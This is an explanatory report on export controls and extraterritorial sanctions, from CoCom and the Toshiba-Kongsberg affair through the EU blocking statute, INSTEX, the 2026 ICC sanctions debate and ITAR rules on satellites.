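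This leverage does not explain why CoCom lasted so long. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and in 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that whatever leverage had existed was gone. Officials in West Germany, France and Japan still thought the committee was useful, and all accepted the need to control military exports. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that in the early 1950s NATO had decided to rely on better technology instead of matching the Warsaw Pact's troop numbers. An ally that sold that technology to the Pact would therefore have weakened its own defence.

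Members had commercial reasons too. If a German firm had to give up a sale, common rules made a French firm less likely to take the order. The list also gave Japan a convenient excuse to refuse when Moscow or Beijing asked for ships or aircraft with military uses.

CoCom's longest-running argument was about how much to control. The Europeans wanted to control only goods with a clear military use, while Washington also wanted to control goods that might help the Soviet military indirectly. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and the American national list was longer. After the armistice European governments pressed for cuts, and in August 1954 the members shortened the list to 170 items. They applied stricter rules to China than to the Soviet Union until 1957. CoCom kept a fairly short list, and the United States kept a longer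 one of its own. In the late 1980s, by Wrubel's count, only 124 of the 214 categories on the main American list matched CoCom's.

The extra American controls affected allied firms because the United States was the only member that also controlled re-exports, including those of items that CoCom did not restrict. Allies often suspected that Washington had commercial motives. In July 1978 President Carter refused to let the American firm Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, but he reversed the decision in April 1979. Some Europeans accused Washington of using such delays to put off foreign competitors, although in this case a French firm eventually won the contract.

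Computers were especially difficult to control because they improved so quickly. In 1977 they made up 63 per cent of approved exceptions by value. According to the National Academies, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting exceptions after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. This made the technical limits in the list more important. By the early 1980s the limits on computers were years out of date and covered small machines that Western shops sold to households. In July 1984, after long negotiations, the members freed the simplest computers, kept controls on more powerful ones and added controls on some software. The agreement removed controls that the Europeans thought were pointless and gave Washington stricter rules for the technology it cared about most.

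### The propeller machines

Around the start of 1980, Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organisation, began looking for machines that could cut large ship propellers. A small Japanese trading company, Wako Koeki, put it in touch with Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba Corporation. In 1981, Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four MBP-110 milling machines for about $17 million.

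Wicken (1988), in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a Norwegian study of the affair, says the machines were two storeys high and could make propellers up to 11 metres across. They could move along nine axes at once to cut complicated curved surfaces very precisely. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the numerical controllers, the computers that guide the cutting, for about $2 million.

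CoCom's rules allowed sales of machines that worked on two axes at once, but not three or more. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model for an electric power utility in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian authorities that its controllers were also a two-axis version. The equipment actually went to Leningrad's Baltic shipyard. Wako Koeki's trade with Vietnam had already drawn export officials' attention, so a much larger trading house, C. Itoh, handled the sale. Nobody at the ministry questioned the licence, and customs officers in Japan and Norway were not equipped to check whether a machine matched its papers.

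Two of the machines were in place by December 1983. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) also lists an April 1983 sale of four smaller five-axis machines, worth $10.7 million. Toshiba Machine disguised them as drilling machines.

The sale probably came to light because of a quarrel over money. Hitori Kumagai, who had represented Wako Koeki in Moscow, lost his job and reportedly threatened to expose the sale unless Toshiba paid him. It did not, and in December 1985 he wrote to CoCom. Pentagon officials said they had discovered the sale from other clues. A Detroit newspaper published the story on 27 April 1987.

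### Did the sale make Soviet submarines quieter?

The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines partly by listening to their propellers, and an American spy, John Walker, had told Moscow how well this worked. A more precisely cut propeller makes less noise, so the machines were useful to the Soviet navy. Many American officials went further and blamed the machines for a sudden loss of the West's advantage. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO had once been able to hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away, but now only from 10. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to make up for it. King's College London found estimates of the damage ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

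With a range that wide, it seems unlikely that anybody knew. Soviet submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. The Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was already quieter than earlier boats. Noise also depends on the hull and the machinery inside it. American officials changed their minds about which machines mattered, and by June 1987 they thought that the Soviet Union was using the five-axis machines for submarine propellers and the nine-axis ones for aircraft carriers.

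Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that much of this equipment ended up at military sites. The Toshiba machines may well have contributed to the improvement, but it is hard to credit them with most of it.

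### Punishment in Japan and Norway

Norway and Japan both acted before Congress did, as the chronology in the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (1987) shows. Norway's chief prosecutor ordered a police investigation on 27 February 1987, and Japan reopened an earlier inquiry in April at Washington's urging. On 15 May the Japanese government banned Toshiba Machine from trading with 14 Soviet-bloc countries for a year and stopped C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. Police arrested two senior Toshiba Machine officials. The heads of Toshiba Corporation, the parent company, resigned in July, although the corporation's own investigation concluded that the parent had known nothing about the sale.

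In March 1988, a Tokyo court fined the company 2 million yen, about $16,000, and two employees received suspended sentences. The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union* puts the fine at $100 million, but that figure seems to come from an estimate of the business the company lost through the ban.

Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, including its Moscow office, and replaced the head of the parent company. But the two-year limit for bringing charges over export violations expired on 4 June 1987. The police had investigated eight people and charged one, a sales manager, with giving false information to the licensing authorities.

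Both countries then strengthened their laws. On 4 September 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for export violations from three years to five, which also gave prosecutors more time to bring cases. The law also let the government ban offenders from exporting for three years instead of one, and covered illegal exports of services as well as goods. The trade ministry planned to increase its inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway proposed a ten-year limit for bringing prosecutions, sentences of up to five years, and controls on technology and services. Nearly three years after the scandal, the National Academies found that Japan was committed to far more rigorous controls than ever before.

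### The American sanctions

On 1 July 1987, nine members of Congress smashed Toshiba stereos with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, a scene that opens *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown, 2023). The Senate had just backed a ban of at least two years on all imports from Toshiba and Kongsberg. Toshiba's American sales were worth billions of dollars a year, so the ban would have cost it far more than it had earned from the machines sold to the Soviet Union.

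The Reagan administration opposed the ban. In a September statement, the White House (1987) argued that the real problem was weak national export controls, which allied governments had to fix. Officials also expected mandatory sanctions to provoke retaliation and make allies less willing to cooperate. Large American companies lobbied against the ban because they depended on Toshiba parts and products. Apple relied on Toshiba for a printer. The Los Angeles Times' *Citing Sales to Soviets, Conferees Place Import Curbs on Toshiba* reported that several cabinet members had warned that a harsh penalty could lead Reagan to veto the entire trade bill.

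The US Congress passed a much milder version in August 1988, as part of the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. Their parent companies were barred from US government contracts for the same period, but Toshiba could still sell televisions and computers to everyone else. Congress also exempted spare parts, components that American manufacturers needed, contracts signed before 30 June 1987, and essential defence goods with no other supplier.

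Even the ban on Toshiba Machine was slow to take effect. Four months after Reagan signed the Act, the company was still shipping machinery to the United States because the White House had not told customs officers how to apply the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Still Exports to U.S. Despite Ban* (1988). An order from the White House (1988) brought the sanctions into force on 28 December. Japan's trade minister had already called the plan "deplorable" because Japan had itself punished the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tokyo Blasts U.S. Action on Toshiba*.

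### Did coercion work?

The dates suggest that American pressure had some effect. Japan reopened its investigation because Washington asked it to, and the Japanese cabinet approved the tougher law a month after the Senate vote. The sanctions took effect more than a year after the law passed, so if coercion helped bring about the reform, it was through the threat of sanctions.

But Washington was asking for much less than it had in 1982. Japan and Norway had agreed to the CoCom limit on milling machines and applied it under their own laws, and the companies had lied to get their licences. The two governments could punish the companies without accepting that American law applied in their countries. Wrubel points out that the machines involved no American goods or technology, so Washington could not easily have claimed authority over the sale itself, as it had over the pipeline contracts.

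The broken laws cannot explain everything, because the two cases differed in other ways. Soviet submarines directly threatened Japan and Norway, while the Europeans had wanted Soviet gas. Japan also had a great deal to lose in the American market. Breaches of CoCom rules did not always bring this kind of pressure. Washington had overlooked earlier ones for fear of breaking up the committee, and the sanctions that Congress imposed in 1988 did not cover the firms behind the other 140 machines. American threats probably made Japan act faster and more severely, and Japan could probably give way fairly easily because it had already accepted the rule.

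Congress drew a similar distinction for future cases. Under the 1988 Act, the President had to impose sanctions only if a foreign company had broken its own country's CoCom-based rules and the breach had substantially improved Soviet military capabilities. He could spare a parent company that had not knowingly broken the rules if its government had an effective export control system at the time. An ally could therefore protect its largest companies by enforcing the common rules well.

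### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet bloc collapsed, and its members dissolved it on 31 March 1994. They kept many of the controls in their national laws, and in 1996 they and other countries launched a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. *Revising export control lists* (2018) describes it alongside the separate groups that deal with nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology.

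Wassenaar has lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, but it has no official target comparable to the Soviet bloc. Its stated aim is to prevent build-ups of arms and technology that could destabilise a region. Russia and several of its former Warsaw Pact allies were among the 33 founding members, and membership had grown to 42 by the end of 2017.

Wassenaar members agree on the control lists by consensus, but each government decides for itself whether to license a particular sale, a principle called national discretion. Members tell one another about certain refusals, and another member can still approve a similar sale, although it may have to report doing so. Wassenaar members can veto adding an item to the lists, but they cannot veto one another's sales of listed items, as CoCom members could.

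This worked while members broadly agreed on what belonged on the lists, and they settled some difficult questions, including encryption in 1998. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many members were trying to deny Russia advanced technology but needed its consent to add that technology to the common lists, and the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. Members have still agreed on some technical revisions, but they have been largely unable to add important new technologies, so the United States and its allies have had to negotiate those controls outside Wassenaar and add them to their national lists one country at a time.

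## Cuba, Iran and the European blocking statute

Washington's allies never joined its embargo on Cuba, and in the 1990s European companies were still investing in Iranian oil and gas. In 1996 Congress passed two laws that authorized penalties against foreign companies for doing this kind of business. The European Union responded with a blocking statute that forbids European companies to obey those laws, and by 1998 the EU had won waivers from the penalties it objected to most. When President Trump restored sanctions on Iran twenty years later, the EU updated its statute, but most large European firms still left Iran.

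### The British model

Britain had already passed a similar law, the Protection of Trading Interests Act, in 1980, mainly because of American antitrust cases. Westinghouse, an American maker of nuclear reactors, had promised power companies far more uranium than it owned. The price then rose several times over, and in 1976 Westinghouse sued 29 uranium producers, including companies in the British Rio Tinto-Zinc group, for running a cartel. The producers had organised it outside the United States after the US government effectively closed the American market to foreign uranium. American antitrust law gives a successful plaintiff three times its losses, and British ministers thought this let a private company punish foreigners for what they did abroad.

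Under the 1980 Act, a minister can identify a foreign measure that regulates international trade, reaches conduct outside the foreign country and threatens British trading interests. The minister can then forbid companies to comply with it, with an unlimited fine for those that disobey, and can stop them handing documents to foreign courts. British courts cannot enforce a foreign judgment for multiple damages, and a British defendant that has paid one can sue to recover the part above the plaintiff's real loss. If an American court awarded $30 million for a loss of $10 million, a defendant that paid in full could claim back $20 million in Britain, though it would probably collect only if the plaintiff had assets there.

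British ministers chose when to use these powers and against which measures. They sent directions to individual companies during the pipeline dispute, and in 1992 they invoked the Act against an American law that stopped US-owned companies abroad from trading with Cuba. That trade had been worth about $700 million in 1991. The EU's later statute binds every European company automatically but leaves enforcement to the member states.

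### Two American laws of 1996

On 24 February 1996 Cuban fighter jets shot down two small planes flown by a Cuban exile group from Miami, killing four people. Less than three weeks later President Clinton signed the Helms-Burton Act, which he had resisted.

Title III of the Act lets Americans sue anyone who "traffics" in property that the Cuban government confiscated after the revolution. Trafficking can include owning, occupying or profiting from the property. A Spanish hotel company that built on a confiscated beach could be sued in Miami for the value of the land, and in some cases for three times that value. People who were Cuban citizens when they lost their property and later became Americans can also sue. This especially annoyed European governments, because a state can normally take up an international claim only for somebody who was its national at the time of the loss.

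Title IV bars executives of such companies, and their spouses and young children, from entering the United States. In July 1996 the State Department used it against senior people at Sherritt, a Canadian mining company that was processing Cuban nickel.

The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act followed in August. It applied to any company that invested $40 million or more within a year in Iranian or Libyan oil and gas, and the threshold for Iran soon fell to $20 million. The President had to impose at least two of six penalties. He could, for example, deny the company export licences, stop American banks from lending it more than $10 million a year, or ban its products from the United States.

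The laws allowed the President to suspend the right to sue under Title III for six months at a time, and to waive the oil and gas penalties if he found that the national interest required it. The EU's negotiators concentrated on getting him to use these powers.

### What the European regulation requires

The EU adopted its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, on 22 November 1996. The foreign laws listed in its annex are exclusively US sanctions against Iran and Cuba, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2021). A European company that refuses to sell a machine to China because of US export controls therefore does not break the statute. The statute overlaps slightly with technology controls, because since 2018 the annex has included the US Treasury's Iran regulations, which contain the American-content test described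 earlier for foreign goods going to Iran.

Article 2 requires a company's directors and managers to tell the Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects the company's economic or financial interests.

Under Article 4, foreign judgments based on the listed laws have no effect in the EU. An American family that wins a Title III case against the Spanish hotel company cannot use the judgment to seize a hotel in Mallorca, though it can still try to seize the company's property in Florida.

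Article 5 forbids compliance with the listed laws, including through a subsidiary or by deliberately failing to act. It covers a company organised in an EU country even if Americans own it. But it does not require anyone to trade with Cuba or Iran. A firm may leave either country because business there is bad, and outsiders may be unable to tell whether it left for that reason or because of sanctions.

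As an exception, the second paragraph of Article 5 lets a company ask the Commission for permission to obey the American law if disobeying would seriously damage its own interests or the EU's. The Commission consults a committee of member states before deciding.

Article 6 lets European companies recover losses that the listed laws cause them. It works best in a Title III case, where the European defendant can sue the American plaintiff and try to seize the plaintiff's assets in Europe. A company that has paid a fine to the US Treasury has a harder time recovering the money, because state immunity protects the US government.

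Article 9 requires each member state to set penalties that are effective, proportionate and dissuasive. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the compliance ban is €500,000.

### How the EU got its waivers

The EU had also complained to the World Trade Organization about Helms-Burton in May 1996, and the WTO set up a panel that November. The United States replied that the Act was a matter of national security and that the panel had no authority to judge it. A ruling was risky for both sides, because a US loss might turn Congress against the WTO, which was less than two years old, while a US win would mean that any government could defend an embargo by calling it a security measure.

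In December 1996 the EU adopted a common policy on Cuba that tied closer cooperation to progress on human rights and democracy. Clinton cited this kind of allied effort when he extended the suspension of Title III the next month. In April 1997 the EU and the United States reached a first understanding, in which the EU suspended its WTO case and the administration said it expected to keep suspending Title III as long as the Europeans kept promoting democracy in Cuba.

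A harder test came that September, when the French oil company Total, with Gazprom of Russia and Petronas of Malaysia, signed a $2 billion contract to develop part of South Pars, Iran's huge offshore gas field. The contract was far above the threshold in the 1996 law. Total had recently sold its American refining business, which made it less vulnerable, and the French government supported the deal. In May 1998 the administration waived the penalties for all three companies. It cited European cooperation against terrorism and weapons proliferation, and indicated that other EU companies could expect the same treatment.

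As Clark had predicted, Congress never made the changes to Helms-Burton that the 1998 understanding depended on. But Clinton and the next two presidents kept suspending Title III, so the Europeans got most of what they wanted from the White House alone.

It is hard to say how much the blocking statute contributed, because the EU also pursued the WTO case and moved some way towards American policy on Cuba and Iran, and the administration had never much liked Title III. The statute probably helped by showing that European governments would not quietly let their companies comply, but it was one of several reasons for Clinton to use powers he already had.

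### Total returns to South Pars and leaves again

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Total returned to South Pars in 2017, leading a $4.8 billion project with Chinese and Iranian partners. On 8 May 2018 Trump pulled the United States out of the agreement and gave foreign companies up to 180 days to end their business in Iran.

France, Germany, Britain and the EU asked for exemptions in June 2018, and Washington refused in July. Meanwhile, the EU added the restored sanctions to the annex of its blocking statute. According to the European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?*, the update took effect on 7 August, the day the first sanctions returned.

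Total had already explained in May why it would leave its Iranian project unless it got an American waiver. US banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing, and American shareholders owned more than 30 per cent of the company. It had more than $10 billion of capital in the United States but had spent less than €40 million on the project. It got no waiver and withdrew.

The shipping line Maersk and the carmakers PSA and Renault also cut back or stopped their Iranian business. Just as the updated statute came into force, Daimler announced that it was suspending its plans there. The EU also changed its rules so that the European Investment Bank, its public lender, could finance projects in Iran. The bank's president, Werner Hoyer, said it could not take an active role there because it raised so much of its money on international markets, including in dollars. EU exports of goods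 to Iran fell from about €10.8 billion in 2017 to about €4.5 billion in 2019, and imports, mostly oil, fell from about €10 billion to less than €1 billion.

The American threat had changed considerably since 1998. Under the 1996 law, companies that made large oil investments risked penalties, but the President could choose fairly mild ones. Starting in 2010, Congress passed laws threatening to cut foreign banks off from their accounts at American banks. A company could no longer protect itself just by selling its American refineries, because its bank might refuse to handle its Iranian payments. Trump also wanted European companies to leave Iran, whereas Clinton had wanted to avoid punishing them.

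### One bank's choice

A hypothetical German bank illustrates what European banks faced in 2018. It earned €3 million a year from handling payments for exporters to Iran and €900 million a year from business that depended on its dollar accounts in New York.

Suppose a bank earns €3 million in fees from Iranian business and €900 million a year from dollar accounts. If it keeps the Iranian business, it risks losing the dollar accounts. If it drops the business and admits that it is obeying US sanctions, it loses the fees and can face a German fine of up to €500,000. Assuming the maximum fine is certain, dropping Iran costs €3.5 million. If losing the dollar accounts would cost one year's income from them, the bank does better by dropping Iran whenever it puts the chance of losing them above 3.5 in 900, or about 1 in 257. Without the fine, the threshold would be 1 in 300, so the fine hardly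 changes the decision.

The EU would need very large penalties to change the bank's decision. If the bank puts the risk of losing its dollar accounts at 5 per cent, its expected loss from staying is €45 million. The expected penalty for dropping Iran would have to exceed €42 million. If authorities punished one violation in ten, each fine would need to exceed €420 million, or 840 times the German maximum.

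The calculation leaves out ordinary American fines. The Commission's 2021 report gives the civil maximum as $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, with possible prison sentences for deliberate violations. Banks also remembered BNP Paribas, which in 2014 agreed to pay nearly $9 billion for handling payments involving Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and lost the right to clear some dollar payments for a year. BNP had sent the money through the United States and concealed where it came from, so its case doesn't directly show what would happen to a bank that used only euros, but it made the size of the possible loss easy to imagine.

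The bank can also ask the Commission for permission to comply with the US sanctions, which means identifying itself and waiting for a decision. Or it can end the relationship and cite commercial reasons, or give none. The second option costs less and attracts less attention, and European courts have spent years deciding when a firm may lawfully take it.

### What companies reported and what courts decided

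Although reporting is compulsory, the European Commission received only 63 notifications between August 2018 and March 2021, or about two a month for the whole EU. They came from people and organisations in 12 member states, with 35 about Cuba and 28 about Iran. A few companies reported that they were reluctant to invest, and the Commission thought that many more probably were too. A company that had obeyed the American sanctions would also have had little reason to draw attention to itself.

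The notifications show that the harm often came from other European firms. Banks closed accounts and delayed or blocked payments, some of which had no connection with Iran or Cuba. Software suppliers, airlines and shipping companies broke off contracts with customers that the United States had not sanctioned. One postal company refused to deliver a package to Cuba, citing the US embargo.

National courts disagreed about whether companies could drop customers because of US sanctions. In October 2018 a Hamburg court let a bank drop a logistics company because of the sanctions risk, reasoning that the statute did not oblige companies to keep trading against their commercial interests. Six weeks later another chamber of the same court ordered Telekom Deutschland to restore the phone and internet services of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, until its contracts expired. A Dutch court told the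 software company Exact, which an American investment firm had bought, to keep supplying a distributor that sold its products in Cuba. Italian courts twice ordered banks to continue a service or release money. A French court criticised a bank for closing an exporter's account without notice, but accepted that possible US sanctions were a legitimate reason to end the relationship.

The Telekom case went to the EU's Court of Justice, which decided *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* on 21 December 2021. Telekom was in a difficult legal position because it had ended the bank's contracts in November 2018, days after the United States put the bank back on its sanctions list, and had given no reason.

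The court held that the ban on compliance applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. A company can still end a contract without giving reasons where national law allows it. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was complying with US sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason, so withholding its reasons now protects it much less than before.

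The judges then softened the rule. A national court can annul a termination that breaks the statute, but it has to consider whether forcing the company to continue would harm it disproportionately. The court should weigh the likely losses and whether the company had asked the Commission for permission to comply with US sanctions, which Telekom apparently had not. Deutsche Telekom, the parent company, earned about half its revenue in the United States. The companies with the most to lose there are also the most likely to comply with US sanctions, and they may therefore have the best argument for an exception.

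A second case concerned that permission. Washington sanctioned IFIC Holding, a German company owned by an Iranian state investor. Clearstream, a German company that holds securities for investors, then blocked IFIC's dividends. In April 2020 the Commission authorised Clearstream to comply with the sanctions. IFIC challenged this in court, complaining that the Commission had not heard its side or given it adequate reasons. The EU's General Court dismissed the case in July 2023, holding that the Commission did not have to hear IFIC first or weigh its interests against Clearstream's. A large financial company with a good case for an exemption can therefore get one without its customer being consulted.

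### INSTEX

In January 2019, France, Germany and Britain tried to solve the banking problem by setting up INSTEX, a company in Paris meant to let European firms trade with Iran without moving money between Europe and Iran.

Suppose a German firm sells €1 million of medicine to an Iranian hospital, and an Italian firm buys €1 million of Iranian pistachios. Through INSTEX, the Italian importer would pay the German exporter. In Iran, a matching institution would arrange for the hospital to pay the pistachio seller. Both sellers would be paid without any bank having to transfer money between Europe and Iran.

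INSTEX needed roughly equal trade in both directions. Europe had mostly bought oil from Iran, and once European refiners stopped, Iran sold Europe little else that could be set against European exports. INSTEX also began with food and medicine, which US sanctions already largely exempted. It could not protect a pharmaceutical company from losing American customers or investors if the US government objected.

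INSTEX, the payment channel European governments had built, completed only one transaction, a shipment of medical goods in March 2020. Its shareholders, by then ten European governments, closed it in March 2023 and blamed Iran for blocking further deals. Iran had complained for years that the Europeans were too afraid of Washington to make it work.

### Does the statute do anything?

The events of 2018 are the main evidence that the blocking statute does not work. The European authorities have also rarely tried to enforce it. On Line Opinion's *One case in thirty years* (2026), an opinion article critical of Germany's record, reports that only one German proceeding to impose a fine has become public since 1996, and that the authorities dropped it.

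An Austrian case supports the view that the statute is a bargaining tool. In 2007 the bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans because an American investment fund, Cerberus, was buying it. The Austrian government opened proceedings under the blocking statute, then dropped them after BAWAG obtained permission from Washington and reopened the accounts. The earlier Canadian dispute over Cuban clothing at Wal-Mart also ended with the company obeying the local law.

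US judges have occasionally taken the blocking statute into account too. The Commission's report records two Title III cases in which US courts paused the proceedings while a European defendant asked the Commission for permission to take part. A delay of months or years can help a company facing a large claim.

The blocking statute succeeded when the business at stake was minor to Washington and American officials or judges could give way without abandoning a major policy. The statute gave them a reason to do so, and the company could cite it in making its case. In 2018, however, the Europeans were asking Trump to give up the main purpose of his sanctions. A threat to fine European companies could not persuade him, because those companies would bear the cost.

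The same feature limits its use against technology controls. When Washington stops a European firm from selling an advanced machine, it usually cares a lot about that machine. Firms also need American parts, software and service engineers to build the next one. The EU could list the relevant US export rules in the annex, but a manufacturer that lost its American suppliers would have little use for a legal right to ignore those rules.

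### Attempts to reform it, and the International Criminal Court

The Commission announced in January 2021 that it would consider strengthening the statute, and held a public consultation that autumn. No amendment seems to have followed. The part of the statute covering Iran has lost much of its purpose, because the EU restored many of its own sanctions on Iran in September 2025, after United Nations sanctions returned.

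A new dispute over the International Criminal Court (ICC) then revived interest in the statute. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister. Washington sanctioned ICC officials in response, and on 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the court itself. Washington issued temporary licences for some dealings, including one that ends on 7 April 2027.

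The case tests whether the EU will use the blocking statute against an American measure it strongly opposes, although it doesn't involve export controls. Euronews' *US sanctions threaten ICC's survival, MEPs warn Brussels* (2026) reported that members of the European Parliament from across the political spectrum wanted the Commission to add the sanctions to the statute's annex. A coalition of groups that support the court made the same request in CICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026), and warned that European banks, insurers and technology companies could face secondary sanctions. In *The Clock Is Ticking*, Reboul (2026) argued that the Commission should act before the licence expires.

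James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher, was more doubtful about the statute in the Asser Institute's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). He thought most EU companies would rather pay a European fine than risk losing access to the American financial system. The statute also could not force American suppliers to keep serving the court, and a court official had said that more than 90 per cent of the ICC's work relied directly or indirectly on US companies at the start of 2025. Sexton preferred political pressure on Washington, guarantees for Dutch companies that keep serving the court, and help in replacing American suppliers.

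His prediction about companies fits what happened in 2018. But waiting also has drawbacks. In October the court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, complained that firms did not know whether they should obey the sanctions or what would happen if they refused. *UCM'den AB'ye ABD yaptırımlarına karşı "bir an önce" harekete geçme çağrısı*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı on his interview with Politico, also quoted his hope that Europe would not use time for dialogue as a reason to delay protecting the court. Listing the sanctions would at least settle what European law requires, and might help a small supplier with no American business resist pressure from its bank.

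The Commission has neither committed to using the statute nor ruled it out. In November Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called it a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating*. On 4 December the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, said the EU was ready to take any measure needed to protect the court, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. He would not say whether that included the statute. In 2018 an update to the annex took effect two months after the Commission decided on it. At the same pace, the Commission would have to act by early February 2027 to have the law in place when the licence runs out in April.

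### The Anti-Coercion Instrument

The blocking statute puts pressure on European companies, while the EU's newer Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, lets the EU put pressure on the foreign government. The instrument applies when another country uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. Possible responses include tariffs, limits on services and investment, and exclusion from public contracts.

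The Commission first examines the foreign measure. It can then propose that the Council, where the member states vote, formally find that coercion is taking place. The finding requires the support of a qualified majority, at least 15 of the 27 governments representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The EU then tries to negotiate. If that fails, the Commission can propose countermeasures, which a qualified majority of member states can block.

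The EU seems never to have used the instrument, although leaders have called for its use. After Trump threatened higher tariffs in May 2026, President Macron of France urged the EU to use it against the United States, according to *欧盟应对新一轮关税战或打六张牌* (王, 2026), an article in a Chinese state magazine about Europe's options. In October, France and Germany asked for a separate tool that could respond faster, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026).

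Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) argued in *Europe needs new trade tools* that the EU already had what it needed against coercion and that the obstacle was political. Schaupp developed the argument in *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, published by the Global Trade Policy Observatory in November 2026. The paper counts 27 publicly documented cases of economic coercion against EU countries since 2016. The broadest case hit seven countries, and 12 of the 27 member states do not appear in any, so the countries under pressure have never had enough votes by themselves to get a formal finding.

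Schaupp proposes that the Commission should make the finding, while member states keep control of the response. Governments could then no longer block the finding because they fear countermeasures. Countries that are not under pressure can support those that are, so the figures do not show that a vote would always fail, but they do show how much the instrument depends on governments taking a risk for another country. A finding by the Commission would not remove that dependence, because the same governments could still block the countermeasures.

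It is also unclear when a US technology control would count as coercion. If Washington forbids a Dutch company to sell a machine to China, it is trying to change what the company does and what China can buy. If it threatens to do so unless the Dutch government adopts a matching control, it is trying to change Dutch policy, which is much closer to the EU's definition. Hlaváček (2026), in *Europe and US Need a Plan for Economic Friendly Fire*, warned that new US sanctions legislation was already on course to conflict with the EU's anti-coercion rules. Europeans also considered countermeasures against the MATCH Act, a US bill on chipmaking machines. Very few EU countries make those machines or their most important parts. To use the anti-coercion instrument, they would need support from about a dozen governments that would lose little from the American control and could lose a lot in a trade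 war.

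## Satellites and encryption: controls that allied firms worked around

European banks obeyed American sanctions on Iran because they could not do without dollars. Satellite makers and programmers could more easily avoid American rules. In the 2000s European firms sold satellites they advertised as free of controlled American parts, and in the 1990s programmers in dozens of countries sold or gave away encryption software while American companies needed permission to export theirs. The export controls probably helped some of these competitors, but both industries were also growing abroad for other reasons. Critics of export controls often go further and say that the controls created the competitors.

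### Satellites become munitions

In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite made by the American company Loral. An insurance broker would not arrange cover for more launches without an explanation, so engineers from Loral and its rival Hughes joined a committee that reviewed the Chinese investigation. The committee pointed to other possible faults, but the companies had no American licence to give this advice. The Pentagon thought the advice had very likely led the Chinese to the real fault, and some in Congress feared that it would also improve China's missiles. Loral eventually paid a $14 million fine, according to *ITAR Reform*, by the law firm Milbank.

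Commercial communications satellites moved from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's looser rules in 1996. Congress then passed a law that returned them to the munitions list from 15 March 1999 and took away the President's power to reverse the decision. This put them back under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which also cover tanks and missiles. The Los Angeles Times (2000) reported that by December 2000 some of the law's strongest supporters were conceding that Congress might have gone too far.

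The change mattered to allied companies because ITAR had no de minimis threshold like the 25 per cent one in the Commerce rules. Under what exporters call the see-through rule, an American part stays under ITAR control after a foreign firm builds it into something larger. A French company that put one $500 American connector, modified for use in space, into a $200 million satellite would have needed the State Department's permission to deliver the satellite to a customer in another country or send it to a foreign launch site. No other country controlled re-exports of foreign satellites in this way, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012).

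The State Department refused to license satellite exports to China and nearly always approved those to friendly countries, though companies had to wait for approval. In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 allies and partners. It approved 95.7 per cent without conditions and another 4 per cent with them.

### The "ITAR-free" satellite

According to *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020), the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" version of its Spacebus 4000 satellite in 2002, which supposedly contained nothing from the munitions list. Alcatel's satellite business later became part of the French-Italian firm Thales Alenia Space. A 2008 American diplomatic cable, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, names three of these satellites built for China. The first, APStar 6, was launched in April 2005. Thales also built an ITAR-free satellite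 for the Indonesian operator Indosat so that a Chinese rocket could launch it.

Component makers also changed their plans. In Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008), an executive at Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, said the company had bought a lot of American material before the 1999 change but had since cut back because of licence delays. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) repeats an account that a year-long European Space Agency study of ITAR led to a new version of a star tracker, a camera that tells a satellite which way it is pointing, that used French components instead of American ones.

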